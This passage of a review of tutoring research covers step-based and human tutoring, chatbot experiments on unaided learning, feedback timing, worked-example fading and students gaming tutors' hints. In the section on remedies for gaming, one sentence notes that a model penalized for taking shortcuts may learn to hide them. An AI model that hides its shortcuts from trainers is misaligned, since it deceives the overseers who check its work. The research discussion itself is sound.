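Other experiments were too small to show that two methods are equally good. When a student made a conceptual error, Andes displayed about a paragraph of text, while a version called Andes-Atlas taught the same content by dialogue. In the three comparisons that controlled the content, with 26, 21 and 12 students, those using Andes-Atlas never did significantly better, and in one they did somewhat worse (d = 0.34, p < 0.10). But an experiment with 26 students in two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about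 1.1 standard deviations.

In a physics course that LearnLab describes, 15 students did their homework with human tutors available, 15 used a step-based program and 15 worked as usual. The effect sizes were 1.31 for the human tutors and 1.01 for the program, but the difference was not reliable. The tutors and the program also taught a problem-solving method that the third group may never have seen. Kulik and Fletcher, who divide by the control group's standard deviation, give 0.78 for the program in the same experiment. Given such differences in method, VanLehn's 0.76 and 0.79 are effectively equal, and the 0.21 advantage of human over step-based tutors in his direct comparisons could be real or noise.

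Chi, Jordan and VanLehn suggest that finer interaction could help, and that the plateau may instead reflect poor decisions by the tutors in these experiments about how to use it. Their evidence comes from Cordillera, a physics tutor that decides at many points whether to ask the student for the next piece of reasoning or to state it. The researchers first had Cordillera choose at random with 64 students, then used reinforcement learning on the results to find rules for choosing. The 29 students taught with the rules meant to increase learning gained 0.84 standard deviations more than the random group.

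The tutor's small decisions therefore matter, at least when good ones are compared with random ones. The experiment didn't include an ordinary step-based tutor, so it cannot show whether good decisions lift students above the plateau. The plateau may partly reflect how well the tutors of the time used fine-grained help, so an overseer should be cautious about treating it as a limit on all such help.

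### Later reviews and a biology class

Ma, Adesope and colleagues (2014), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes*, combined 107 effects from 14,321 participants. Students using tutoring systems did better than those in large-group teaching (effect size 0.44) and those using textbooks or workbooks (0.36). Human tutors did better than the systems by 0.11, but the difference was not significant and rested on five studies with 404 participants. This small difference fits the plateau. The review is weaker evidence about the rise from answer-based to step-based tutoring, because it counted some answer-based programs as tutoring systems.

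Ma and colleagues set aside nine comparisons with students who received no instruction, for which the average effect was 1.23. The choice of comparison group can therefore change the result more than the choice of grain.

The choice of test can also change the measured effect. The median effect across Kulik and Fletcher's 50 evaluations was 0.66, but the average was 0.73 on tests written locally to match the course and only 0.13 on standardized tests. Students who used one early version of the algebra Cognitive Tutor showed a similar gap, with effects of 0.99 on problem-solving tests designed for the course and 0.36 on standardized ones. Kulik and Fletcher argue that the programs taught what they were designed to teach, and that many standardized tests measured something else. Whether or not they are right, the large effects are evidence of learning close to what the tutor taught, and the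 evidence of transfer is much weaker.

Results from ordinary schools are also less impressive. The largest evaluation that Kulik and Fletcher included covered nearly 10,000 algebra students in each of two years. The Cognitive Tutor had an effect of −0.06 in the first year, when it was new to the teachers, and 0.20 in the second. *Multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026) attributes the success of these programs both to step-level guidance and to the way they choose each student's next problem and continue until the student masters the skills. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (2024) combines 265 randomized trials of tutoring more broadly, and the effects are much smaller in the trials that most resemble large American programmes.

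Olney and colleagues compared Guru, a dialogue-based tutoring program modelled on expert tutors, with human tutors. Thirty-four tenth-graders at an American high school took part for nine weeks in 2011. In tutoring weeks, they spent about 35 minutes with either Guru or a human tutor, and switched the following week. They took tests before and after each session, and again one to two weeks later. The tests also covered topics the students had studied only in class.

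| Condition | Before | Immediately after | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru | 41% | 64% | 55% |
| Human tutor | 43% | 63% | 56% |
| Class only | 44% | 49% | 40% |

The students forgot some of what they had learned, but the advantage of tutoring lasted. Compared with the first test, the gains were 0.71 standard deviations for Guru and 0.66 for the human tutors on the immediate test, and 0.36 and 0.39 on the delayed test. Scores on the untutored topics fell too, so the advantage over those topics changed little. Guru's was 0.50 immediately and 0.45 later, and the human tutors' was 0.44 and 0.47.

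Scores did not differ significantly between human tutoring and Guru on either test. The human tutors were biology students or recent graduates with one day of training, and they taught groups of two to four, while Guru taught students individually. Tutored topics also got an extra session, so the experiment measures the value of additional tutoring, not of guidance at a particular level of detail.

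### Changing the help within one lesson

Experimenters can better isolate the effect of help by keeping the subject and exercises the same. Corbett and Anderson did this in *Locus of Feedback Control in Computer-Based Tutoring* (2001), with a tutor for the programming language LISP. One version responded to each error immediately and required the student to correct it before going on. A second flagged errors immediately but let the student decide when to fix them. A third checked the work only when the student asked. A fourth group of students had no step-by-step help.

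Kulik and Fletcher list 30 tutored students and ten untutored students, who worked through five lessons in about twelve hours. They report an effect size of 1.00 for tutoring. The three tutored groups did equally well on the tests, but the students who were corrected immediately finished the exercises fastest. By the assistance formula, immediate correction was the best choice because it produced the same learning in less time. However, with so few students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in learning.

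Borek, McLaren and colleagues (2009), in *How Much Assistance is Helpful to Students in Discovery Learning?*, varied the amount of help more widely. Chemistry students had 40 minutes in a simulated laboratory to mix solutions that would reach a target temperature. To do so, they had to discover that the temperature change is proportional to the concentration. The three conditions were:

- **Inquiry:** no hints, and feedback only on the final solution, followed by the correct one if the student was wrong (47 students).
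- **Tutored:** three levels of hint on request, and error messages only when the student was far off track (16 students).
- **Direct instruction:** an instruction before every step, with any departure from the prescribed path marked wrong, even if it would have worked (23 students).

The groups did not differ on test questions similar to the practice problems, but the tutored group did significantly better than both others on conceptual questions. The assistance formula allows a middle level of help to work best, as it did here, when students learn less from succeeding with heavy help. Students with higher pre-test scores did especially well in the tutored group compared with similar students in the other groups. Borek and colleagues suggest that these students were better at deciding when to ask for help, or more motivated.

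A serious weakness of the experiment is that technical faults removed 63 of the 150 students from the analysis, all of them from the two conditions with more help, which lost about six in ten of their students. Borek and colleagues say that the losses did not affect the random assignment, but this holds only if the faults were unrelated to how students worked. The students with more help also had the main problem divided into four subtasks, so hints were not the only difference between the conditions. The result is encouraging for help on request, but it needs repeating with larger groups.

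Another way to vary the help is to give students worked examples, which are complete solutions to study. McLaren, Lim and Koedinger ran three experiments in stoichiometry, the arithmetic of chemical reactions. Some students solved only tutored problems, while others alternated worked examples with tutored problems. Both groups learned about the same amount, but the students who alternated took 21% less time. Showing students the whole answer to some problems therefore did not measurably reduce their learning, as long as they had to solve the next one.

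That result depends on the learner's level of skill. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples* (2001), Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues trained apprentices in mechanical trades. At first the apprentices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems, but the reverse was true as they gained experience. Kalyuga and colleagues argue that the examples became redundant, since a learner who already knows the steps gains little from reading them again.

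Prior knowledge also mattered in the physics experiments, where dialogue helped the students for whom the material was too hard and made no reliable difference to the others. In the chemistry experiment, however, the stronger students made the best use of hints. But students there could ask for hints or ignore them, while readers of a worked example are given every step. Beginners may need help without having to ask for it, and stronger students may do better when they control the help they get.

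### When feedback makes performance worse

Feedback can also lower performance. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations, in settings well beyond tutoring. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the effects were negative. Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was praise or criticism explained the spread.

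Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback becomes less effective as it shifts attention from the task to the person. Their further analyses supported this, although features of the task also mattered in ways they could not fully explain. For example, telling a student that a step confuses a product of −1 with a product of 0 keeps attention on the algebra, while comparing the student with the rest of the class may make them think about their own ability.

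Tutoring systems have a much better record. Tutored students scored higher in 46 of the 50 evaluations Kulik and Fletcher reviewed. One likely reason is that these programs comment mainly on steps and principles. But the two reviews measured different things. Kluger and DeNisi looked at performance, which feedback can raise or lower without changing what someone has learned, while Kulik and Fletcher used later tests to compare whole courses of instruction. Neither average can show whether a particular piece of feedback will help a particular student.

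## Experiments that withdraw the help and test students again

Researchers can distinguish learning from dependence on help by randomly assigning students to practise with or without it, then giving both groups the same unaided test. If the helped students do worse than the others, the help hindered their learning, even if they score higher than they did before the lesson.

Work done with help does not show how much someone has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes two competitive programmers who produce equally good work with AI, although one uses it to replace practice and the other to get more out of practice. A contest that bans AI could reveal the difference in their skill.

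### A school experiment with two chatbots

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the procedure and scores in detail.

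About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions each, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem used the same idea as one of the practice problems. Both parts counted towards the students' grades. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period:

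- **Control:** the textbook and the students' own notes.
- **GPT Base:** a chatbot running GPT-4, with instructions to help the student solve the problem. It usually gave the solution to anyone who asked.
- **GPT Tutor:** the same model, with the correct solution and a list of common mistakes from teachers in its prompt. Its instructions were to give hints a little at a time and never the full solution.

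The main analysis covers 839 students. In the table, the scores for the two chatbot groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot, adjusted for previous grades.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. Their lead in practice was 36 percentage points, and almost none of it remained once they lost the chatbot, since the margin of error on their exam result is roughly −3 to +2 points. Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

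GPT Tutor seems to have beaten GPT Base in practice mainly because its prompt contained the correct solution, so its lead is not a sign of better teaching. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", the message students sent most often, it was right only 51% of the time. On problems that GPT Base always got right, its estimated practice gain was 36 points, about the same as GPT Tutor's 34.

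The evidence is mostly against another possible explanation for the poor exam results, that those wrong answers taught students faulty methods. Where GPT Base tended to use a faulty method on a practice problem, students did worse on that problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Weak evidence suggested that its arithmetic slips carried over to the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying answers. They point out that arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as faulty methods did, although students should have been able to catch the slips.

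This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having the solutions and in withholding them, so the comparison cannot show which change prevented the harm. The exam also came minutes after the practice and used new but very similar problems, so it did not measure whether students would remember an idea in a month or could use it somewhere unfamiliar.

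### Programmers and fraction problems

Programmers who learned a new tool with AI also did worse when tested without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 regular Python users who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

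The AI group scored 4.15 points lower (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary of the study gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. During the tasks, the median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned something by fixing those errors without help, as VanLehn's case for withholding help would predict.

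How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, and the four who had it write everything averaged 39%. The four who kept asking it to debug or check their code averaged 24% and were also the slowest. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the score differences may reflect differences between the programmers themselves. The quiz covered concepts they had used minutes earlier and did not ask them to write any code, so it measured neither transfer nor lasting memory.

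Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used larger samples and simpler material. In two of their three experiments, adults recruited online solved fraction problems, and some participants had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. They lost access to the assistant without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these problems and the control group solved 74% (d = −0.45).

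The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and the AI could help a weak participant reach three. In total, exclusions for any reason removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test given before practice, and the two groups lost similar shares of participants. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77% (d = −0.20), a gap less than half as large as the first but still statistically significant.

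Some of the loss may have been of effort rather than skill. Participants could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on their answers. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the control group skipped 11%. This difference accounts for about half of the gap in problems solved. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was small and not significant.

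Liu and colleagues also asked the AI users in the second experiment what they had used it for. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who wanted hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI, solved 89%. They had practised much as the control group had but scored 12 points higher, so the people in these groups probably differed in ways that the three easy questions before practice did not reveal. The gap between those who wanted hints and those who wanted answers may therefore not be due to how they used the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. In its experiment with logic puzzles, people chose whether to ask for AI help, and they asked more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once it was gone.

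### Results that disagree

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, found no significant harm with a similar fractions task. Their assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only to participants who explicitly asked for it, and fewer than 40% did. On the unaided test, the group that had been given AI help scored 62% and the group without it 65%. The margin of error is wide enough to include a loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, so the two results are compatible.

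The same experiment tried two ways of discouraging requests for answers. Some learners saw messages between problems about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skills. They asked for fewer answers and had about 1.5 times the odds of solving each test problem. The improvement was significant in the planned one-sided test, but the usual two-sided confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.98 to 2.33) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Awarding more points for answers reached with less help did not significantly change answer requests or test performance.

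Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got a different result. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the laboratory sessions allowed AI and the rest prohibited it. On an immediate test without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. They also wrote somewhat better essays at that point, without AI, on a new question about the same topic, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.083).

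The results may differ because the tasks did. These students had to understand and remember facts, which a chatbot's explanations contain, while the Turkish students had to carry out a procedure, which they don't get to practice when a chatbot does it for them. This remains a guess, because *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference between knowledge tasks and problem-solving tasks.

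The way students used AI is another possible explanation. Contractor and Reyes read the students' conversations and found that 61% of the AI users had only worked with it, mostly asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work for them. The essays from that 9% were rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's when they had AI, and slightly below a week later without it. That group was probably fewer than ten people, but Contractor and Reyes also collected six experiments that randomly assigned how learners used AI. Four found that steering learners away from simply taking answers raised their later unaided scores.

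The measured benefit of help also depends on what the comparison group has. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants in which learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% for practice without help. The control group in Turkey had just watched a teacher solve examples and had a textbook open, so hints had less to add.

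The table lists the main results in standard deviations. A negative number means that students who had practised with AI did worse than those who had not.

| Experiment | Unaided test | When | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | New problems closely matched to practice | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | New problems closely matched to practice | Same session | −0.01 |
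| Shen and Tamkin | Questions on concepts just used | Same session | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | More fraction problems | Same session | −0.20 |
| Maier and colleagues | More fraction problems | Same session | −0.09 |
| Contractor and Reyes | New questions on the same topic | Same session | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes | New questions on the same topic | One week later | +0.21 |

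None of these tests measured transfer to a substantially different kind of problem, and only one was given more than a few minutes later. The results in the table lean negative, but Contractor and Reyes put the average across 14 other studies at +0.19, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That average shows that AI help need not harm learning, but many of those studies used chatbots designed for teaching, so it is not evidence that unrestricted answers are good for learning.

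*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results from such short experiments do not by themselves show a lasting loss of skill. The evidence over longer periods is mostly observational. The paper cites a study of several hospitals in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, but other things may also have changed. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) followed 203 students through a university course with a general-purpose chatbot. Knowing how much help the chatbot's replies gave a student barely improved predictions of unaided exam scores. However, more than 95% of the replies either explained an approach or supplied a solution, so the study had few students who received little help to compare with the rest.

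### How often and how soon feedback should come

Researchers used this design to study how people learn movements long before chatbots existed. In 1984 Salmoni and colleagues proposed the guidance hypothesis, which holds that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice but harms later learning, because learners rely on it and neglect information from their own senses. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, call the predicted switch a reversal effect, in which the group given more feedback does better during practice but worse on the test.

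Winstein and Schmidt's 1990 experiments became the standard evidence. People practised moving a lever in a set pattern. Some got feedback on their error after every attempt, while others got it after only half of their attempts, mostly early in practice. A day later, the group that had received less feedback did better on a test without feedback.

The reversal has not proved general. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) reviewed the research and found that it appeared only with particular laboratory tasks, after long practice, and when learners were adjusting aspects of a movement such as its force or timing. They concluded only that feedback after every attempt is unnecessary. If frequent feedback creates dependence, the advantage of less feedback should differ between a test straight after practice and one about a day later. A later paper, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments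 fails to detect significant change*, found no significant difference between the two.

Individual experiments point in several directions:

- In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learned an unfamiliar way of coordinating their arm joints with sounds as feedback. Those who heard the sounds on every attempt remembered the movement better than those who heard them on half, both immediately and later.
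- In *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill*, the gymnasts who received less frequent feedback did better on the later tests.
- In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people practised a balance task with feedback on none, 33%, 67% or all of their attempts. Only the 67% group improved and kept the improvement. No group did better than the others on a second balance task, so there was no sign of a difference in transfer.

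Letting learners decide when to receive feedback looks much less promising after allowing for unpublished failures. *Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning* found a benefit of around 0.6 standard deviations on later tests across 26 studies, but also signs that journals had favoured positive results. McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) corrected for this bias in a broader set of experiments in which learners controlled some part of their practice, and the estimate fell to about 0.1.

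*ManyClasses 1* (Fyfe, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on the timing of feedback in ordinary coursework. In 38 college classes, students received feedback on assignments either immediately or a few days later, and the researchers compared their scores on later class assessments. The average difference was 0.002, and the narrow interval, from −0.05 to 0.05, is good evidence that the delay made almost no difference on average. But the feedback arrived after students had finished the work, so the result does not apply to a tutor that interrupts them at a faulty step.

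### Removing worked steps as students improve

A tutor can also withdraw help gradually during practice instead of all at once before the test. In one method, called backward fading, the student takes over the steps of a solution one at a time, starting with the last. For example, the first problem in a lesson might be the quartic x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0 with every step worked out: the substitution t = x², the two values of t, and the square roots. The next problem leaves the square roots to the student, the one after that also leaves the values of t, and the last leaves every step.

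Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill tested fading, the gradual removal of worked steps, in 2003 with students learning probability. Earlier experiments had found that fading helped students with problems like those they had practised but not reliably with less similar ones. The 2003 study added prompts that asked students to identify the principle behind each worked step. Fading with prompts improved scores on both kinds of problem and took no extra time. This is better evidence of transfer than the chatbot experiments provide, although the prompts may account for much of the improvement.

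How quickly help should fade depends on the student. In 2003 Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues described the "expertise reversal effect", a pattern they had seen in several experiments. Guidance that helps novices stops helping, or does harm, as they gain knowledge. The trade apprentices who outgrew worked examples are one case. The usual explanation is that attention is limited and reading familiar steps uses some of it. The arithmetic of mixed groups is a different reason to withdraw hints from a model as it improves, but it leads to similar practical advice.

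Salden, Aleven and colleagues applied the idea to a geometry Cognitive Tutor in 2010. One version of the tutor removed worked steps on a fixed schedule, and another removed each kind of step once the student seemed to understand it. In two small experiments, one in a laboratory and one in a classroom, students with the adaptive version learned the most. All students had the tutor's usual hints and feedback throughout practice, so the experiments support fading worked steps but did not test fading all help.

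The chatbot experiments do not show the same reversal. Bastani and colleagues found little or no sign that the effects differed between the groups of students they had planned to compare. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers at every level of experience averaged higher scores without AI, although the least experienced group had only four people. Contractor and Reyes cite one experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, the opposite of what the expertise reversal effect would suggest. They cite another in which adults with less education kept some of their gains. A chatbot's help depends on what the user asks for, unlike a worked example, which gives every reader the same steps. The senior lawyers may have benefited because they knew what to ask and could judge the reply, just as the stronger chemistry students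 may have known when to ask for a hint.

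## Records of students who exploit the help, and attempts to stop them

Students who control their own help can also use it to avoid learning. Computer tutors have had this problem for most of their history, and Baker, in *Gaming the System*, traces the first report to 1973, when students worked at teletype machines. Some teachers and researchers later called this behavior "sleazing", a high-school student's word, until Baker ran a contest in 2003 for a term more suitable for print and a colleague proposed "gaming the system".

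### Two weaknesses in a helpful tutor

Some students click through a tutor's hints to reach the last one, the bottom-out hint, which gives the step away. They typically study that hint for a while before following it, according to LearnLab's *Help abuse*. Students can also guess systematically, because the tutor marks each entry immediately. They can type 1, 2, 3, 4 or tick every box in turn until the tutor accepts something. If a tutor offered five substitutions for the quartic in a menu, a student who knew no algebra would need three guesses on average and at most five. Designers who block one of these methods may leave the other open.

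Hint sequences are partly a defence against gaming. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) explains that Cognitive Tutors moved from answers on demand to several levels of hint partly because students overused the answers. Many of these tutors also let students advance only once they show skill, which the tutor judges from the first attempt at each step, so a correct fourth guess earns no credit. But a patient student can still finish a lesson without learning it, because a tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and teachers sometimes move slow students ahead to keep them with the class.

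### Gaming in five classrooms

Baker and colleagues tested whether students who game a tutor learn less than students who waste time in other ways. They observed 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, who spent two class periods with a tutor on scatterplots. An observer watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, out of the corner of the eye, while appearing to look at someone else. The observers chose the order of students before class so that dramatic behaviour would not draw more of their attention. They recorded gaming when a student made several rapid, systematic errors or help requests during those 20 seconds. They made 563 observations, about eight per student.

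The students were working or talking about the work 82% of the time, and the table covers the rest. Its last column gives the correlation between how often students did each activity and their score on a test after the lesson, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one.

| Behaviour | Share of time | Students seen doing it | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-task conversation | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
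| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Inactivity | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Other solitary off-task behaviour | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

Only the correlation for gaming was statistically significant. It was about as strong as the correlation between the final test and what students knew before the lesson (0.32), and it barely changed (−0.34) after adjustment for prior knowledge and general achievement. If learning depended only on time spent working, conversation should have mattered more than gaming, because it took up almost four times as much of the lesson.

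The eight students who gamed most averaged 8% on the test before the lesson and 44% afterwards. Another 24 students started just as low, at 7%, but the observers never saw them gaming, and they reached 68%. The 24-point gap in final scores is large, but with only eight students in one group it could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The measure of gaming was also crude. Observers saw gaming in three per cent of 563 observations, or about 17 times, and 17 students gamed at least once, so most of these students must have been caught only once. A student seen gaming once would count as a heavy gamer if observed eight times but not if observed eleven times. Such measurement error usually weakens a correlation, so the true relationship could be stronger than −0.38, but the comparison of the eight heavy gamers with the others is weak evidence.

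Boredom does not seem to explain the gaming. The heavy gamers spent 15% of their time on other off-task behaviour, and the students who never gamed spent 14%. Baker and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Gamers may care more about finishing problems than about learning, in which case they would also learn less while working normally. Or they may game on the steps they find hardest. A student who chats with a neighbour still has to face the difficult step afterwards, while a student who games has got past it. Under the first explanation, stopping the gaming would do little good by itself, but under the second it would help if the student then worked on the step.

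### What logs reveal and what they miss

Tutor logs show more abuse of help than the classroom observers saw. Aleven and co-workers found in 2006 that students in one geometry unit abused hints on 36% of their actions, or 14% if a run of rapid requests counts as one action. These figures imply that a typical run was three or four clicks long, about the length of a hint sequence. Such a run takes a few seconds, so gaming can make up a large share of a student's actions but little of their time.

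*In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, describes logs in which students both overused and avoided hints. Students who asked for a hint went on to the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, 82% of the time. But after several errors in a row without a hint, students were more likely to try again than to ask for one.

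Some gaming may do the student little harm. Baker and co-workers distinguished harmful gaming, on steps the student does not know, from harmless gaming, on steps the student already knows. They found some evidence that only the harmful kind is associated with poor learning. A student who has factorised twenty expressions and clicks through the hints on the next one may lose only some practice.

Even on an unfamiliar step, clicking through the hints may do no harm if the student then studies the last one as a worked example. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines found in 2008 that students who spent a long time on this last, "bottom-out" hint tended to learn more. Koedinger and colleagues think that a small number of students use hints in this way. Their clicks look like gaming until the last hint, where they pause instead of typing the answer right away. But a student who pauses may not be thinking,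 and careful students might both pause longer and learn more for other reasons. It is just as unclear whether a model that copies a supplied answer is learning from it or exploiting the help.

Roll and co-workers later found that when students knew a step poorly, they could be better off trying it first than asking for help. One possible reason is that a hint about a principle means little to someone who has not yet struggled with the problem. Another is that students who keep trying and students who ask for help differ in ways the logs do not record.

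### Is it the student or the lesson?

A tutor should respond to any students who game habitually, and designers should rewrite any lessons that provoke gaming. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, by Huang, Dang and colleagues, cites an analysis of a year of logs from 22 algebra lessons, in which lesson features explained more of the variation in gaming than student characteristics did. Students gamed more when a lesson was abstract, ambiguous or unclearly presented. In 2011 Muldner, VanLehn and co-workers found the opposite in logs from Andes and an algebra Cognitive Tutor, where the student predicted gaming better than the problem did. The two analyses are hard to compare because one examined whole lessons and the other single problems, and they used different programs to detect gaming.

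In a trial reported in *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers*, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024) ran a gaming detector on the logs of students using ASSISTments, an online mathematics homework system. The detector flagged 94% of the students at least once, but found no gaming on 74% of the problems. Students gamed most on questions that asked them to tick every correct option, where guessing is easy. The quarter of students who gamed most accounted for 39% of the gaming.

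A detector that ignores such differences between problems can mislead researchers. Huang and colleagues applied an established detector to 129 students using an algebra tutor and found almost no correlation between gaming and learning (−0.02). In the original version of the tutor, students with more detected gaming scored higher on the final test. The tutor put its menu questions, which students gamed heavily, in later units. Stronger students reached those units sooner, so they met more questions that were easy to game.

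Huang and colleagues then built a measure that gives more weight to gaming where other students rarely game. It correlated more strongly with low learning in three datasets. But they had judged the measure by that correlation, so the result is not independent evidence that gaming harms learning.

A correlation in the logs between gaming the help and learning less has three possible explanations. Gaming may reduce learning, students may game because they are already struggling, or something else, such as low motivation or the order of the lessons, may affect both. Adjusting for earlier test scores only partly separates these explanations. Researchers can learn more by changing how students use help and then measuring what they learn.

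### Remedies that changed how students used help

The simplest remedy is a delay between hints, which makes clicking through them slower and so less attractive. In 2005 Murray and VanLehn made students wait ten seconds for a hint and told them to ask only if they really needed one. According to Vanacore and colleagues, the students used fewer hints but did no better overall. The students with the least knowledge may have improved, but the sample was small and the effect just missed statistical significance. Koedinger and colleagues add that students shifted to other forms of gaming. Baker and colleagues had warned of this "arms race", in which students find a new way to game each redesigned tutor. Trainers who penalize a model for taking shortcuts run a similar risk, because the model may learn to hide them.

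Walonoski and Heffernan displayed graphs of each student's gaming on the screen, where both the student and the teacher could see them. Students gamed less, and the reduction continued in later units without the graphs. The researchers did not measure learning, so the study does not show whether gaming less helped the students with their mathematics.

The Help Tutor was more ambitious because its designers wanted to teach students to use help well. It ran alongside the geometry Cognitive Tutor and compared each action with a set of rules for good help-seeking. Under these rules, students should take time over hints and ask for help when a step was unfamiliar, when they did not know what to do, or when they could not fix an error. If a student broke a rule, the Help Tutor displayed a message, such as a suggestion to use a hint or slow down. Koedinger and colleagues came to regret that it never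 praised students for using help well.

At first, the designers' rules required students to think before attempting any step. In logs from earlier students, quick attempts at familiar steps were associated with large learning gains, so the designers changed the rules to allow them.

Roll, Aleven and colleagues report in *Towards Tutoring Metacognition* two classroom experiments comparing the usual geometry tutor with a version that included the Help Tutor. In the first, with 60 students, the program classified 17% of actions as help-seeking errors, and students who made more of them learned less (correlation −0.42). The second involved 84 students and two geometry units about a month apart. The Help Tutor group also had a lesson on seeking help and exercises in judging their own knowledge.

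The students did use hints better. In the month after the second experiment, when everyone used the ordinary tutor, students who had used the Help Tutor spent 12 seconds reading a hint before asking for another, compared with 8 seconds for the comparison group. They also tended to stop earlier in the hint sequence, though this difference was not quite significant. On a paper test with optional hints, however, they used the hints no better than the comparison group did.

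The two groups also learned about the same amount of geometry in both experiments. Roll and colleagues call the scores a virtual tie, with no trend that a larger experiment might confirm. They had started with a clear correlation between poor help-seeking and poor learning, but improving how students sought help did not increase how much they learned.

They consider several reasons. Poor help-seeking may result from not caring about geometry, so changing it would leave the cause in place. The Help Tutor also checked how long students looked at a hint, but not whether they understood it. Four more seconds of reading may achieve little if the student does not connect the hint to the problem. Students also became barely more careful when they tried to solve steps, so the program changed only part of the behaviour it was designed to change.

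Roll's later finding about trying a step before asking for a hint also suggests that the students may have followed some poor advice. The Help Tutor sent them to the hints when a step was unfamiliar, and hints may have helped least on those steps.

The same researchers, quoted in LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle*, also suggest that students may already know how to use help well but prefer a correct answer now to a benefit later. The second experiment fits this explanation, because students who had used the Help Tutor got better at saying what someone should do in an imagined situation but did not use the hints on the paper test any better. More instruction in help-seeking would not solve that problem, but changing what students gain from a quick answer might.

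A decade later, Aleven, Roll and colleagues wrote in their review *Help Helps, but only so Much* (2016) that they no longer considered on-demand hints about principles as important as they once had. They still recommended that tutors include these hints, because they help in some circumstances.

### Remedies that made students do the work they had skipped

In 2006, Baker and co-workers added Scooter, an animated dog, to the scatterplot tutor. Scooter looked happy while students worked normally and increasingly displeased when a detector found harmful gaming. If a student got an answer by gaming, Scooter gave extra exercises on the idea behind that step or on the step's role in the whole problem. The student could still skip the step but then had to deal with the material in another form.

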